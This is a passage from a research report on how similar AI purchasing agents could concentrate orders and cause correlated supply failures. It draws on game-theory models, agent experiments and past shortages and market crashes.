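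Ezaki and colleagues tested only up-to-date capacity figures. On a busy platform, many agents may read the same figure before any of their orders goes through. Mitzenmacher's results suggest that they would then rush to whichever carrier looked emptiest, but it isn't clear how quickly the benefit would disappear with delayed figures.

Mixing the three companies' models probably did little because all three favoured the same option on the first day. The mixed group's result, 41%, was close to the average of the three models' separate results, but five runs are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The choice of model did matter here, since Claude shippers on their own spread out about as much as GPT shippers who could see remaining capacity.

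#### How far the simulation resembles a real market

The first-day rush is probably larger than it would be in practice. All fifty shippers use the same prompt template with only the priority changed, and all start on the same day with no past dealings with any carrier. Real companies have contracts, build their agents differently and adopt them at different times. For similar reasons, Ezaki and colleagues describe the first-day figure as an upper bound.

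The carriers in the simulation follow the pricing formula. They never adjust their offers to appeal to the agents, and they can't go out of business. Concentration might well be worse if they could do either.

In the simulation, a carrier's reliability affects only its reviews, so shippers that paid 1.48 for a reliable carrier got nothing extra. The finding that better ratings made no difference may not hold where an unreliable carrier loses the goods. The simulation also has no human shippers for comparison, and its demand is steady. In a real shortage, agents that moved on from the favourite carrier would find fewer trucks elsewhere.

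### Guessing what other buyers will do

If agents all make the same prediction about which suppliers will be crowded, they make it wrong by acting on it. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people want to go, but only if no more than sixty turn up. If they all expect a quiet night, all hundred go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody does.

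People who forecast in different ways can do better. Arthur, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), explains that if 70% of the forecasts predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come. Those forecasts would look wrong, and people would start to abandon them.

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, turned El Farol into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few fixed rules for choosing a side based on recent results, and uses whichever rule has done best so far. When players look back at only a few results, the numbers on each side swing more than they would if everyone chose at random. When players look back further, the numbers swing less than they would with random choices, according to *Correlated adaptation of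 agents in a simple market*.

This happens largely because players with short memories have few strategies to choose from and so must share them. A strategy picks one of two sides for each possible combination of past results. Two past results have four combinations, so there are only $2^4 = 16$ strategies, and among a hundred players many will move together. With five past results there are about four billion strategies, and players rarely have the same one.

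#### Language models at the bar

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had groups of three or four commercial language models play a version of the El Farol bar game. With four players and room for two, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the limit in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Four players who each flipped a coin to decide whether to go would exceed it 31.25% of the time.

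The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities the prompts gave the players. With three players and room for one, models told to be cautious exceeded the limit in 25% of rounds, while models told to be optimistic exceeded it in 89%. A sentence that a developer adds to every copy of a purchasing agent could have a similarly large effect on how often the agents crowd one supplier.

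Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a related experiment with seven agents and a resource that could serve between one and six of them. Each agent's small language model predicted demand from recent rounds, and the agent tried to use the resource with a probability based on that prediction. In some versions, agents also learned from their results whether to follow the prediction or do the opposite.

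When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, groups with different models overloaded it more often than the simplest group did, and they overloaded it a lot if they also learned. When it could serve more than about half, the groups that had different models and also learned did best, with almost no overloads.

The result for scarce resources may not support giving every agent the same model, because the simplest group isn't a monoculture in the usual sense. Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, and describes the simplest group as identical language models. But the agents in that group ignore all predictions and make independent random choices. Each tries to use the resource with probability $C/N$, where $C$ is the number of agents the resource can serve and $N$ is the total number of agents, so demand matches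 capacity on average. Whoever sets this probability has to know both numbers, and the other agents in the experiment know neither.

The group closest to a real monoculture, whose identical models learned from their results, did worst under scarcity. So among the groups that learned, those with different models had fewer overloads.

The simplest group works because its agents choose independently. With seven agents and two places, they overload the resource in 32% of rounds, and an average of 0.46 agents are turned away per round. If all seven followed one shared random draw with the same odds, they would overload it slightly less often, in 29% of rounds. But each overload would involve all seven, so the average number turned away would rise to 1.43 per round.

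The models in this experiment are also very small, with 124 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they only continue a series of digits. Johnson argues that cheap devices will run models of this size, which may be true of a car charger. The purchasing agents in the freight simulation run on commercial models that can read prices and past failures, and a rising price gives them a reason to leave before the next order fails.

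### Unstable orders along a supply chain

Purchasing agents may also decide how much to order. Small changes in what customers buy tend to cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the supply chain, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect. One cause is that buyers order more than they need when they expect a shortage.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next one up the chain. Deliveries usually take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and everyone pays for unsold stock and late orders.

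On average, the agents had much lower costs than teams of students. Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, beat the students by 77%, and GPT-5 mini beat them by 33%. But results varied widely between runs with the same customers and prompts. Over thirty runs, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its highest was 8,644.

Long and colleagues call this instability agent bullwhip. To measure it, they repeat the game with identical customer demand and compare how much orders vary between runs at neighbouring stages. If $q_k$ is the order that stage $k$ places in a given week, agent bullwhip occurs when

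$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q_k)}{\operatorname{Var}(q_{k-1})} > 1$$

where the variances are taken across runs. It also occurs when the variance at one stage grows from week to week. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly varied, while those of the distributor and factory varied a lot and became less predictable as the game went on. The same thing happened when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents themselves were causing the swings.

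Asking the model 100 times for each decision and using its most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues think the cause is poor judgement more than random variation, because the models overreact to late orders and fail to account for goods already on the way. A spending limit, which stopped agents from placing huge orders, cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%. Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains cut its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. That training pooled experience from all four stages of the supply chain, which independent companies may not be willing to share. Training a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs did not eliminate extreme orders.

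A popular supplier might face the same problem from many customers at once. If fifty similar buyers' orders vary independently, the variations partly cancel out, and the total varies only about a seventh as much, relative to its size, as a single buyer's orders. If the supplier falls behind and all fifty agents overreact to the delay, their extra orders add up instead. The supplier could then mistake those orders for real demand and order more from its own suppliers. Long and colleagues didn't test this, because each stage of their game has only one buyer.

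## What a supplier's failure costs when demand is concentrated

If suppliers fail independently and equally often, concentrating orders on one of them makes very large losses much more common, even though buyers lose the same amount on average. Very large losses are also the hardest to recover from.

### Same average loss, larger extremes

Suppose each supplier has a probability $p$ of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and supplier $j$ has a share $s_j$ of all orders. Let $X_j$ be 1 if supplier $j$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. The share of orders that buyers lose is

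$$L = \sum_j s_j X_j$$

Each $X_j$ averages $p$ and the shares add up to 1, so the average loss is $p$ however buyers spread their orders. The variance of each $X_j$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying a variable by $s_j$ multiplies its variance by $s_j^2$, and the variances of independent variables add up, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\sum_j s_j^2 = p(1-p)\times \text{HHI}$$

The table shows the effect when $p$ is 5%. The second row uses the five suppliers from the earlier example, with noisy scores ($t$ = 0.20).

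| How buyers spread their orders | HHI | Standard deviation of the loss | Chance of losing anything | Chance of losing half or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten suppliers with equal shares | 0.10 | 7 points | 40% | 6 in 100,000 |
| Five suppliers, noisy scores | 0.22 | 10 points | 23% | 1 in 300 |
| One supplier with 80%, nine sharing the rest | 0.64 | 17 points | 40% | 1 in 20 |
| One supplier | 1 | 22 points | 5% | 1 in 20 |

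When ten suppliers have equal shares of orders, half of demand is lost only if at least five fail in the same year, but when one supplier has 80% of orders, its failure alone is enough. The leader's failure is also enough in the five-supplier case if agents compare suppliers more precisely. With $t$ at 0.02, the leader has 86% of orders, so the chance of losing half of demand or more rises from 1 in 300 to 1 in 20.

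Buyers may take a long time to notice the risk of relying on one supplier. When they use ten suppliers, at least one fails in two years out of five. A single supplier has a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure, and during that time the arrangement will look safer than the one it replaced.

### Why one large loss is worse than many small ones

A buyer whose supplier fails usually looks for another one. That is much harder when most of the market is looking at the same time than when only a few buyers are.

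Suppose all suppliers normally run at 80% of capacity, so each can raise its output by a quarter. If one of ten equal suppliers fails, the other nine need to replace 10% of demand and can produce an extra 22.5%. If two fail, the remaining eight can just cover the gap. But if a supplier with 80% of orders fails, its small rivals can add only 5% of demand, and 75% of orders go unfilled. With the same total capacity and failure rate, and averaged over all possible combinations of failures, 0.16% of orders go unfilled with ten equal suppliers and 3.8% when one has 80% of the market, which is 24 times as much.

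Prices can also rise much faster than the shortage grows. Suppose buyers cut their purchases by about 2% for every 10% increase in price, however high the price goes. Prices would have to rise by about 70% to remove a 10% shortage, and to 32 times their old level to remove a 50% shortage. Many buyers would give up or find a substitute long before that, but sellers often ration scarce goods because removing a shortage through price alone can take such large increases.

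Bringing in a new supplier takes time because buyers may need to test its products or wait for a regulator's approval. Infant formula factories, for example, can't use their liquid production lines to make powder, and they make some specialised products only once or twice a year, according to the National Academies' *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024). Obtaining a new type of container can take up to a year.

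### When one large supplier is safer

A large supplier may be more reliable than its small rivals because it can afford better equipment and more inspections. If the supplier with 80% of orders fails only 1% of the time, while the small ones still fail 5% of the time, the average loss falls from 5% to 1.8%. Buyers who hold large stocks or can easily wait would then do better with the large supplier.

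Buyers who need a replacement immediately might not. With the same spare capacity as before, about 0.8% of orders would go unfilled on average, still nearly five times the share with ten equal suppliers. To match that lower share, the large supplier could fail only about once in 480 years.

The number of plants the supplier has also matters. A company that makes its 80% share in eight separate plants is roughly as safe against fires and floods as eight small companies, but the extra plants won't protect its customers if it goes bankrupt or has to recall everything it makes.

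Using one supplier can also be safer when a buyer needs several different parts. Suppose a manufacturer needs ten parts to operate. If it buys each from a different supplier, and each supplier independently fails in 5% of years, production stops in about 40% of years. If one supplier with the same failure rate makes all ten, production stops in only 5% of years. Using a different supplier for each part adds ways for production to stop without providing the backup that a second supplier of the same part would.

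### How concentration outlasts its cause

Orders may stay concentrated even after buyers stop using the same score, because the suppliers that lost orders may have closed. Suppose each of the five suppliers needs 5% of orders to cover its fixed costs. With $t$ at 0.02, the three weakest get less than 2% of orders combined, so they close. If agents then become more varied and $t$ returns to 0.20, the two survivors split the orders 55 to 45. The HHI is 0.51 and the chance of losing at least half of demand is 1 in 20, compared with 0.22 and 1 in 300 for all five suppliers at the same $t$.

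Meanwhile, the winning supplier becomes harder to beat. It spreads its fixed costs over more orders, which lets it quote lower prices, and it collects more reviews, which the AI shopping agents in the mock-shop tests also favoured. High prices at a crowded supplier push some buyers away, but only if another supplier is still in business.

#### Different sellers, same factory

Buyers can also depend on one supplier without knowing it. The National Academies note that many store brands of infant formula in the US come from a single manufacturer, Perrigo. A parent who switches from one store brand to another may still be buying formula made by the same company.

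Suppose ten sellers have equal market shares, but six buy from the same plant and the other four each use a separate one. The HHI is 0.10 across sellers and 0.40 across plants. If each plant fails 5% of the time, the chance of losing the supply for at least half of demand is about 1 in 20, even though no seller has more than 10% of the market.

More generally, if the failures of any two suppliers have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the loss becomes

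$$\operatorname{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\,[\text{HHI} + r(1-\text{HHI})]$$

With ten equal suppliers and a correlation of 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.55. By this measure, buyers are slightly less protected than with two independent suppliers.

Even manufacturers can't always see these connections. Formula makers often buy ready-made mixes of vitamins and minerals. Industry experts told the National Academies that formula makers have trouble tracing the sources of the ingredients in these mixes, and that few companies seem to produce the mixes. A purchasing agent that compares finished products by price, lead time and rating couldn't tell whether they depend on the same mix producer.

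### Why a network of small suppliers can also collapse

Spreading orders over many small companies doesn't always prevent widespread failure. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, model an economy in which every firm is small. Each firm needs several customised inputs and has a few possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability $x$, which they call its strength. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can itself produce.

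Take a simple version with two inputs and two possible suppliers for each. If a fraction $\rho$ of suppliers can produce, any one of them delivers with probability $x\rho$. The chance that at least one of the two suppliers of an input delivers is $1-(1-x\rho)^2$, and a firm needs this to happen for both inputs. In a very long supply chain, the fraction of firms that can produce must be the same at one stage as at the next, so

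$$\rho = \left[1-(1-x\rho)^2\right]^2$$

When the strength is 0.90, 97% of firms can produce. At 0.85, 86% can, and at 0.844, 81% can. Just below that, the equation's only solution is zero, and all production stops. Each firm that stops makes its customers more likely to stop, and two suppliers per input are no longer enough to limit the spread.

The drop is less abrupt in chains of realistic length. With ten stages and a strength of 0.84, about 83% of firms would still be working. A chain that short would fail only if the strength fell well below the threshold.

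A small decline in every relationship at once can cause the collapse. Isolated accidents don't, because firms have backups for them. Elliott and colleagues give the examples of courts becoming worse at enforcing contracts, businesses finding it harder to borrow, and the uncertainty of the Covid-19 pandemic.

Firms in the model decide how much to spend on strengthening their supply relationships. Elliott and colleagues prove that, under a range of conditions, these choices put the whole network right at the threshold. A planner who wanted the best result for society would never put it there. A firm pays the full cost of making its own supply more reliable, but its customers, and their customers, get part of the benefit. If one product's network becomes fragile, so do the networks of all the products that depend on it.

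The model has no large suppliers, so it isn't evidence that concentration makes networks fragile. It is more relevant to what purchasing agents might do with backup suppliers. A backup costs money and adds nothing to a score based on price, lead time and quality, so an agent may drop it. If many agents did this at once, supply relationships would weaken slightly throughout the economy, which is the kind of shock that is dangerous in the model. Elliott and colleagues did not study this possibility, which is an inference from their model.

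### Shortages under human-run purchasing

People, not AI agents, made the purchases in the shortages described here, often under laws or long-term contracts. These cases show how much buyers can lose when they depend on the same supplier, though each shortage also had causes unrelated to the buyers' choices.

#### Infant formula in 2022

More than half of the infant formula sold in the US goes to families in WIC, a federal food programme for low-income mothers and young children. Since 1989, federal law has generally required each state to choose a single manufacturer for these families through competitive bidding. The company with the lowest net price wins, according to *WIC Infant Formula* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The net price is the wholesale price minus a rebate the company pays to the state. Contracts last 4.7 years on average. Many states seek bids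 as a group, so one decision covers all of them.

Manufacturers' rebates in new contracts for powdered formula peaked in 2020, at an average of 124% of the wholesale price. Companies can afford this because winning a contract also brings them customers outside WIC. Shops give the winning brand more shelf space, and doctors may recommend it to everyone to avoid asking who is in the programme. GAO estimates that winning a contract raises a brand's share of formula sales in a state by 58 percentage points. That calculation excludes brands that don't hold WIC contracts, so the brand's share of the whole market probably rises by less.

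In normal years, this is a good deal for the programme. The rebates saved $1.6 billion in 2023, enough to pay for about 1.3 million participants a month, while the winning product's retail price rose by only 1.7%. But small manufacturers can't match the rebates, and a bidder must supply an entire state with powder, liquid concentrate and ready-to-feed formula. According to GAO, the FTC concluded in 2024 that small companies are essentially shut out of this part of the market.

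In February 2022, Abbott recalled infant formula made at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after inspectors found harmful bacteria there. Abbott closed the plant for about four months, and a flood later closed it again. Abbott had sold 40% of US formula in 2021, and its closest competitor, Mead Johnson, had sold 31%.

The shortage peaked that summer. The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024) reports that shops were out of 18% to 70% of formula products, and of more than 90% in several states, many of which had contracts with Abbott. These rates overstate how often parents went home without formula, because they don't account for substitutes on the same shelf. But 35% of parents in a government survey had difficulty getting formula in autumn 2022, and about 20% still did the following summer. Powdered formula cost only 2% more in 2022 than the year before, while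 prices in general rose by 8%, so the burden on families was mostly time and worry.

The exclusive contracts made it harder to replace Abbott's formula. Small shops that mainly served WIC families had no dealings with the distributors of other brands. Some were also afraid to stock those brands because they might not be able to sell them once the normal rules returned.

The shortage also spread to states that had contracts with Abbott's competitors. These companies had to pay a rebate on every can in their own states, but if they sent the can to an Abbott state, they received the full wholesale price and Abbott paid the rebate. States with different suppliers were therefore still competing for the same formula.

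It is less clear how much of the shortage the contracts caused. According to Agri-Pulse, the FTC argued that relying on one manufacturer makes a single case of contamination more likely to cause a serious disruption. But the market was already concentrated before the law required these contracts. In 1987, three companies made about 99% of US formula. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, fell from 0.43 that year to 0.30 in 2022.

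The National Academies consider the concentration of production in a few plants more important than the concentration of sales. Abbott's Sturgis plant made all of the company's metabolic formula, which is for infants who can't process ordinary formula. WIC contracts don't cover this type of formula, so they can't directly explain why Abbott made all of it in one place.

Other causes made the shortage worse. The pandemic had already disrupted supplies, and stockpiling by families peaked in May 2022, according to the FDA, the US food and drug regulator. Before the shortage, about 99% of formula sold in the US was made there, partly because of tariffs and import rules. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, criticised the FTC for leaving these barriers out of its report. The contracts seem to have made the shortage worse in some states and slowed the recovery, but they didn't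 create the national dependence on a few large plants.

#### Intravenous fluids after Hurricane Helene

Hospitals use bags of sterile fluid to hydrate patients and deliver drugs. One company, Baxter, makes 60% of the US supply, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage* (2025). Reuters gives the same percentage for Baxter's plant in Marion, North Carolina, alone, and puts its output at 1.5 million bags a day. The plant's share was clearly large, but the exact figure is uncertain.

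Hurricane Helene flooded Baxter's IV solutions plant in North Carolina in late September 2024. By 9 October, Baxter had limited customers to 60% of their usual orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Baxter International releases first IV solutions manufactured at hurricane-hit NC facility*. Hospitals postponed elective procedures. By November, about 86% of healthcare providers were reporting shortages, according to Medical Device Network.

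By 21 November, two production lines were running again and the plant had recovered about half its capacity, including 85% of its one-litre bag output (Becker's Hospital Review, *Baxter releases first batch of 1-liter IV solutions post-hurricane*). The FDA approved temporary imports of substitute products in December (AABB, *Updates From Baxter, FDA Address Hurricane Helene's Impact on IV Solutions*, 2024). Baxter restored full orders for two saline products in January but was still rationing other products in mid-February (Baxter, 2025). The FDA declared the saline shortage over on 8 August 2025, more than ten months after the storm, though some other fluids were still scarce.

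The hurricane only partly caused the shortage. Becerra, then US health secretary, wrote in *Letter to Health Care Leaders and Stakeholders on Impacts of Hurricane Helene* that saline, sterile water and one type of sugar solution were already in short supply before the storm. The market had little slack when its largest plant closed, and losing a big supplier does the most damage when slack is low.

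None of these accounts explains how hospitals came to depend on Baxter. US hospitals commonly buy through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate contracts for many hospitals, so a few contracts can direct a lot of demand. The case is evidence of the consequences of depending on one plant, but it is not evidence that a shared way of scoring suppliers caused that dependence.

#### Generic drugs

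Buying on price contributes more clearly to shortages of generic drugs, the unpatented versions of older medicines. Regulators require these versions to be equivalent to the original, so buyers have little reason to pay more for one than another, and they usually can't see how well each factory is run.

In a 2019 report on drug shortages, the FDA examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems preceded 62% of the shortages. The FDA argued that the market doesn't reward companies for running more reliable factories, and that low profits discourage them from investing or staying in business. In the scoring model, reliability is part of a supplier's real worth but has no weight in the score.

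The US shortage of the cancer drug cisplatin shows what can happen when buyers depend heavily on one supplier. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious quality problems at an Indian plant run by Intas Pharmaceuticals, which supplied roughly half of the cisplatin used in the US. Intas stopped production, and the shortage lasted from February 2023 until June 2024.

Some such shortages have causes other than price pressure. Demand for a drug can jump unexpectedly, or a natural disaster can close a well-run factory. The FDA also blamed regulatory and logistical obstacles for slowing recovery. Even at Intas, where low prices may have made it harder to pay for good quality control, the company was still responsible for how it ran the plant.

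## Correlated failures recorded in automated markets

As of late 2026, no AI purchasing agents are publicly known to have caused a joint failure among their buyers. The closest cases come from financial markets, where automated traders have lost money together, and from electricity, where devices responding to the same price can all switch on at once.

### Why purchasing agents have no such record yet

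AI purchasing agents probably don't place enough orders to overwhelm a large supplier by all switching to it at once. They handle only 0.4% of online transactions worldwide, according to etailment's *KI-Shopping-Agenten* (2026). If they placed 0.4% of the orders in some market and all switched to a supplier with 10% of the orders, that supplier's orders would rise by less than 4%. A seller with only 0.01% could still be overwhelmed, because it would suddenly get about 40 times its usual orders.

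AI advice affects far more purchases. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Salesforce expected AI and agents to influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion that shoppers spent online around Black Friday 2026. If many of those shoppers followed the same bad recommendation, their orders would look ordinary to the seller.

In a test by Visa, 22 models from 12 AI companies failed about 43% of their shopping tasks, often by putting the wrong product in the cart. We can't tell from that rate whether the models made the same mistakes. Konstantin Klyagin, whose company tests software for retailers and other clients, told Search Engine Journal in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* that he hasn't seen a verified case of an agent causing a client's checkout to fail. But his team found a sales site that kept two copies of its product data with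 slightly different prices. If the checkout rejects the price shown on the page, a person might refresh the page, but an agent could get stuck. Every agent that tried to buy there could fail in the same way.

Joint losses might also be hard to notice. Some retailers now refuse responsibility for purchases that go wrong, and Target's terms treat anything an agent buys as authorised by the shopper. The losses would then be spread across many shoppers, none of whom could see the pattern.

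#### Three AI companies down at once

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages, which they fixed within two to three hours. A buyer that used one of these companies' models and kept another's as a backup could have lost access to both, though the outages were not themselves a purchasing failure.

SpaceX blamed xAI's outage on a failure at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that use its computers, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity at one of SpaceX's data centres. Some people speculated that users who lost access to Claude and Grok then overloaded OpenAI. If they are right, a shared cause brought down the first two services and a cascade brought down the third.

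More generally, researchers at Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen say that systems from different AI providers can fail together because they share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions (*Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience*, Business Quarter, 2026).

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the US suffered losses that were almost impossible according to their risk models. By the following week, newspapers reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%.

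These funds chose shares by formula, buying those that scored well and selling short those that scored badly (borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later). Because the purchases and short sales were about equal in value, a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on the funds' returns.

*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) argues that many funds had built similar portfolios without knowing it. They had searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many used risk models from the same few vendors. When one or more large funds sold quickly, the shares they had all bought fell and the shares they had all sold short rose. That caused losses at other funds, which then cut their own positions and moved prices further.

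Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo tested this idea with a simple strategy that buys yesterday's worst performers and sells short yesterday's best. If share $i$ returned $R_i$ yesterday and the average share returned $R_m$, its weight in today's portfolio is

$$\omega_i = -\frac{1}{N}(R_i - R_m)$$

where $N$ is the number of shares. A negative weight means selling short.

Competition had steadily reduced the profits from this strategy, from an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. Funds could make up for this with leverage, which means using borrowed money to hold larger positions. Khandani and Lo estimate that a fund needed positions worth almost nine times its investors' money in 2007 to earn what it could have earned with two times in 1998. They used a ratio of eight in their simulation:

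| August 2007 | Strategy without added leverage | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.2% | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.8% | −11.3% | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.9% | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| Friday 10th | +5.9% | +23.7% | 0.0% |

The stock market rose on the first two days, so a general fall in prices can't explain the early losses. Friday's rebound also suggests that the companies were still worth about as much as before.

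Funds that sold before the rebound made their temporary losses permanent. With these returns, a fund that started Tuesday with 100 and changed nothing would have had 93 by Friday evening. A fund that halved its positions after Wednesday would have had 89, and one that sold everything on Thursday evening would have had 75. But lenders can force a fund to sell, and nobody knew on Thursday that prices would recover the next day.

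Losses were also largest where the funds were most likely to trade. When Khandani and Lo divided companies into ten groups by size, the strategy lost 9.3% in the fourth-smallest group over the three bad days, before leverage. It gained 2.5% among the smallest companies, whose shares are hard for large funds to trade.

The same strategy hardly lost money in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management began to collapse. Khandani and Lo suggest that less money was invested in such strategies then, that funds borrowed less, and that fewer of them also held the troubled bonds. A shared rule therefore seems to have become dangerous only once many leveraged funds used it.

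#### What transaction records added

In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for the start of the selling in records of about 805 million trades. They simulated portfolios built on five common measures, such as a company's accounting value relative to its share price. The results suggest that funds began selling in July. A burst of selling on 1 August lasted 45 minutes, and a longer one on 6 August lasted from the opening of the market until 1 p.m.

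From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying what others urgently need to sell seem to have pulled back. That left fewer buyers just when funds most wanted to sell. The traders who could hold their positions longer earned more that week.

All of this evidence is indirect, so Khandani and Lo can't tell who sold first, or whether a lender forced the sale or a fund decided to reduce its risk. In their first paper, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later, they thought even the people directly involved might not have understood the wider situation.

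### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with one very large order, unlike the 2007 losses, in which many funds held similar positions. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the US securities and futures regulators, released their joint findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

According to the regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. on a day when prices were already moving sharply. These contracts let traders bet on, or insure against, changes in the S&P 500 index. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

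A rule like this sells faster when other traders are more active, even if they are only passing the same contracts back and forth. It sells 1,800 contracts a minute when volume is 20,000 a minute and 9,000 when volume is 100,000, although there may be no new buyers who want to keep them. One of the regulators' lessons, reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), was that high trading volume isn't a reliable measure of how easy it will be to sell.

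The program sold 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes. By then, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. At 2:45:28, the exchange automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover.

Trading in individual shares and funds remained disrupted. Falling prices had triggered stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once a price drops below a set level, and few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, the E-mini was almost back to its price before the crash.

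#### Traders with limited room

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the traders who normally buy from sellers and sell to buyers within the same day. Over the four days studied, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they couldn't absorb an order for 75,000. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by Huang and Wang in which staying ready to trade is expensive, so traders keep too little capacity for a sudden rush of orders. In this theory, that shortage alone can cause a crash, without any bad news.

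High-frequency traders have received much of the blame for the crash. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders didn't cause it but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the abstract of the published version, they claimed only that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. Unchanged trading could still have done harm, because a pattern that does no damage on a normal day can make a crash worse.

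Researchers also disagree about the large sale. The data company Nanex argued that none of the program's orders were set to trade immediately at the best available price, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were. They also suggest that the usual link between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down.

### MakerDAO's auctions on 12 March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency, which in 2020 was mostly ether, and receive DAI, a coin meant to be worth one dollar. If the deposit's value falls below a set percentage of the loan (150% for ether in 2020), the system auctions the deposit, and automated bidders called keepers offer DAI for it.

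On 12 March 2020, as markets fell worldwide at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day. Many loans fell below the limit at the same time. So many people tried to trade that transaction fees soared, and bids that offered the usual fee got stuck. Some keepers also ran out of DAI.

An auction could close ten minutes after a bid, so a keeper whose rivals were stuck could win by offering nothing. About a third of the auctions ended this way, and the winners took ether worth about $8 million for free. MakerDAO ended up more than $5 million short and covered the gap by creating and selling new tokens. It also extended the bidding time to six hours.

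Independent breakdowns can't plausibly explain so many failures. Suppose each auction has five keepers, and each is unavailable 10% of the time for its own reasons. At least four would be unavailable in about 1 auction in 2,200. A shared cause can remove most of them at once, even if each one is normally reliable.

Some of the keepers probably ran the same code, because the organisation behind MakerDAO had published a ready-made bidding program that anyone could use. The blockchain records which account placed each bid but not which software it used, so the bids alone can't show how many keepers ran that program. Keepers running different programs would still have faced high fees and a shortage of DAI. The case is therefore good evidence that bidders failed together, but only weak evidence that shared code was the cause.

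### Electric cars on the same tariff

Many electricity companies charge less at night to move demand away from the early evening. If all devices wait for the same cheap hour, they can create a new peak higher than the old one.

Suppose 1,000 homes each have an electric car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If drivers plug in at random times between 5 and 11 p.m. and charge immediately, about a third of the cars charge at once for most of the evening, using about 2.3 megawatts. The homes use another 1 megawatt, for a total of 3.3. If every charger instead starts at midnight, when a cheap rate begins, the cars draw 7 megawatts, more than twice the old peak even before adding what the homes use.

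Muratori and Rizzoni (2016), in *Residential Demand Response*, simulated households whose devices automatically respond to electricity prices. Simple time-of-day tariffs led to new peaks in electricity demand that could exceed the original ones. Giving households different price schedules reduced the problem.

Nobody in this example makes a mistake about the price, and no charger copies another. The company set the price in advance, so it doesn't rise when everyone responds. Online shops and suppliers with fixed price lists can have the same problem. But a carrier that raises its price every day, as in the simulated freight market, eventually drives some buyers away.

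### What is known about AI traders

Regulators have warned about this kind of failure, mostly by reasoning about how it could happen. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead financial firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress. It also discussed firms' reliance on a small number of AI providers.

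The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identified both risks in 2024. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, focused on how authorities could measure them, which many had only recently begun trying to do.

Some experiments suggest that language models copy each other less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave models a classic test of herding. Each trader gets a private but unreliable clue about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to trade. Compared with people, the models relied more on their own clues and less on what the market was doing. But they did herd when the instructions explicitly guided them towards maximising profit and herding was the most profitable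 choice.

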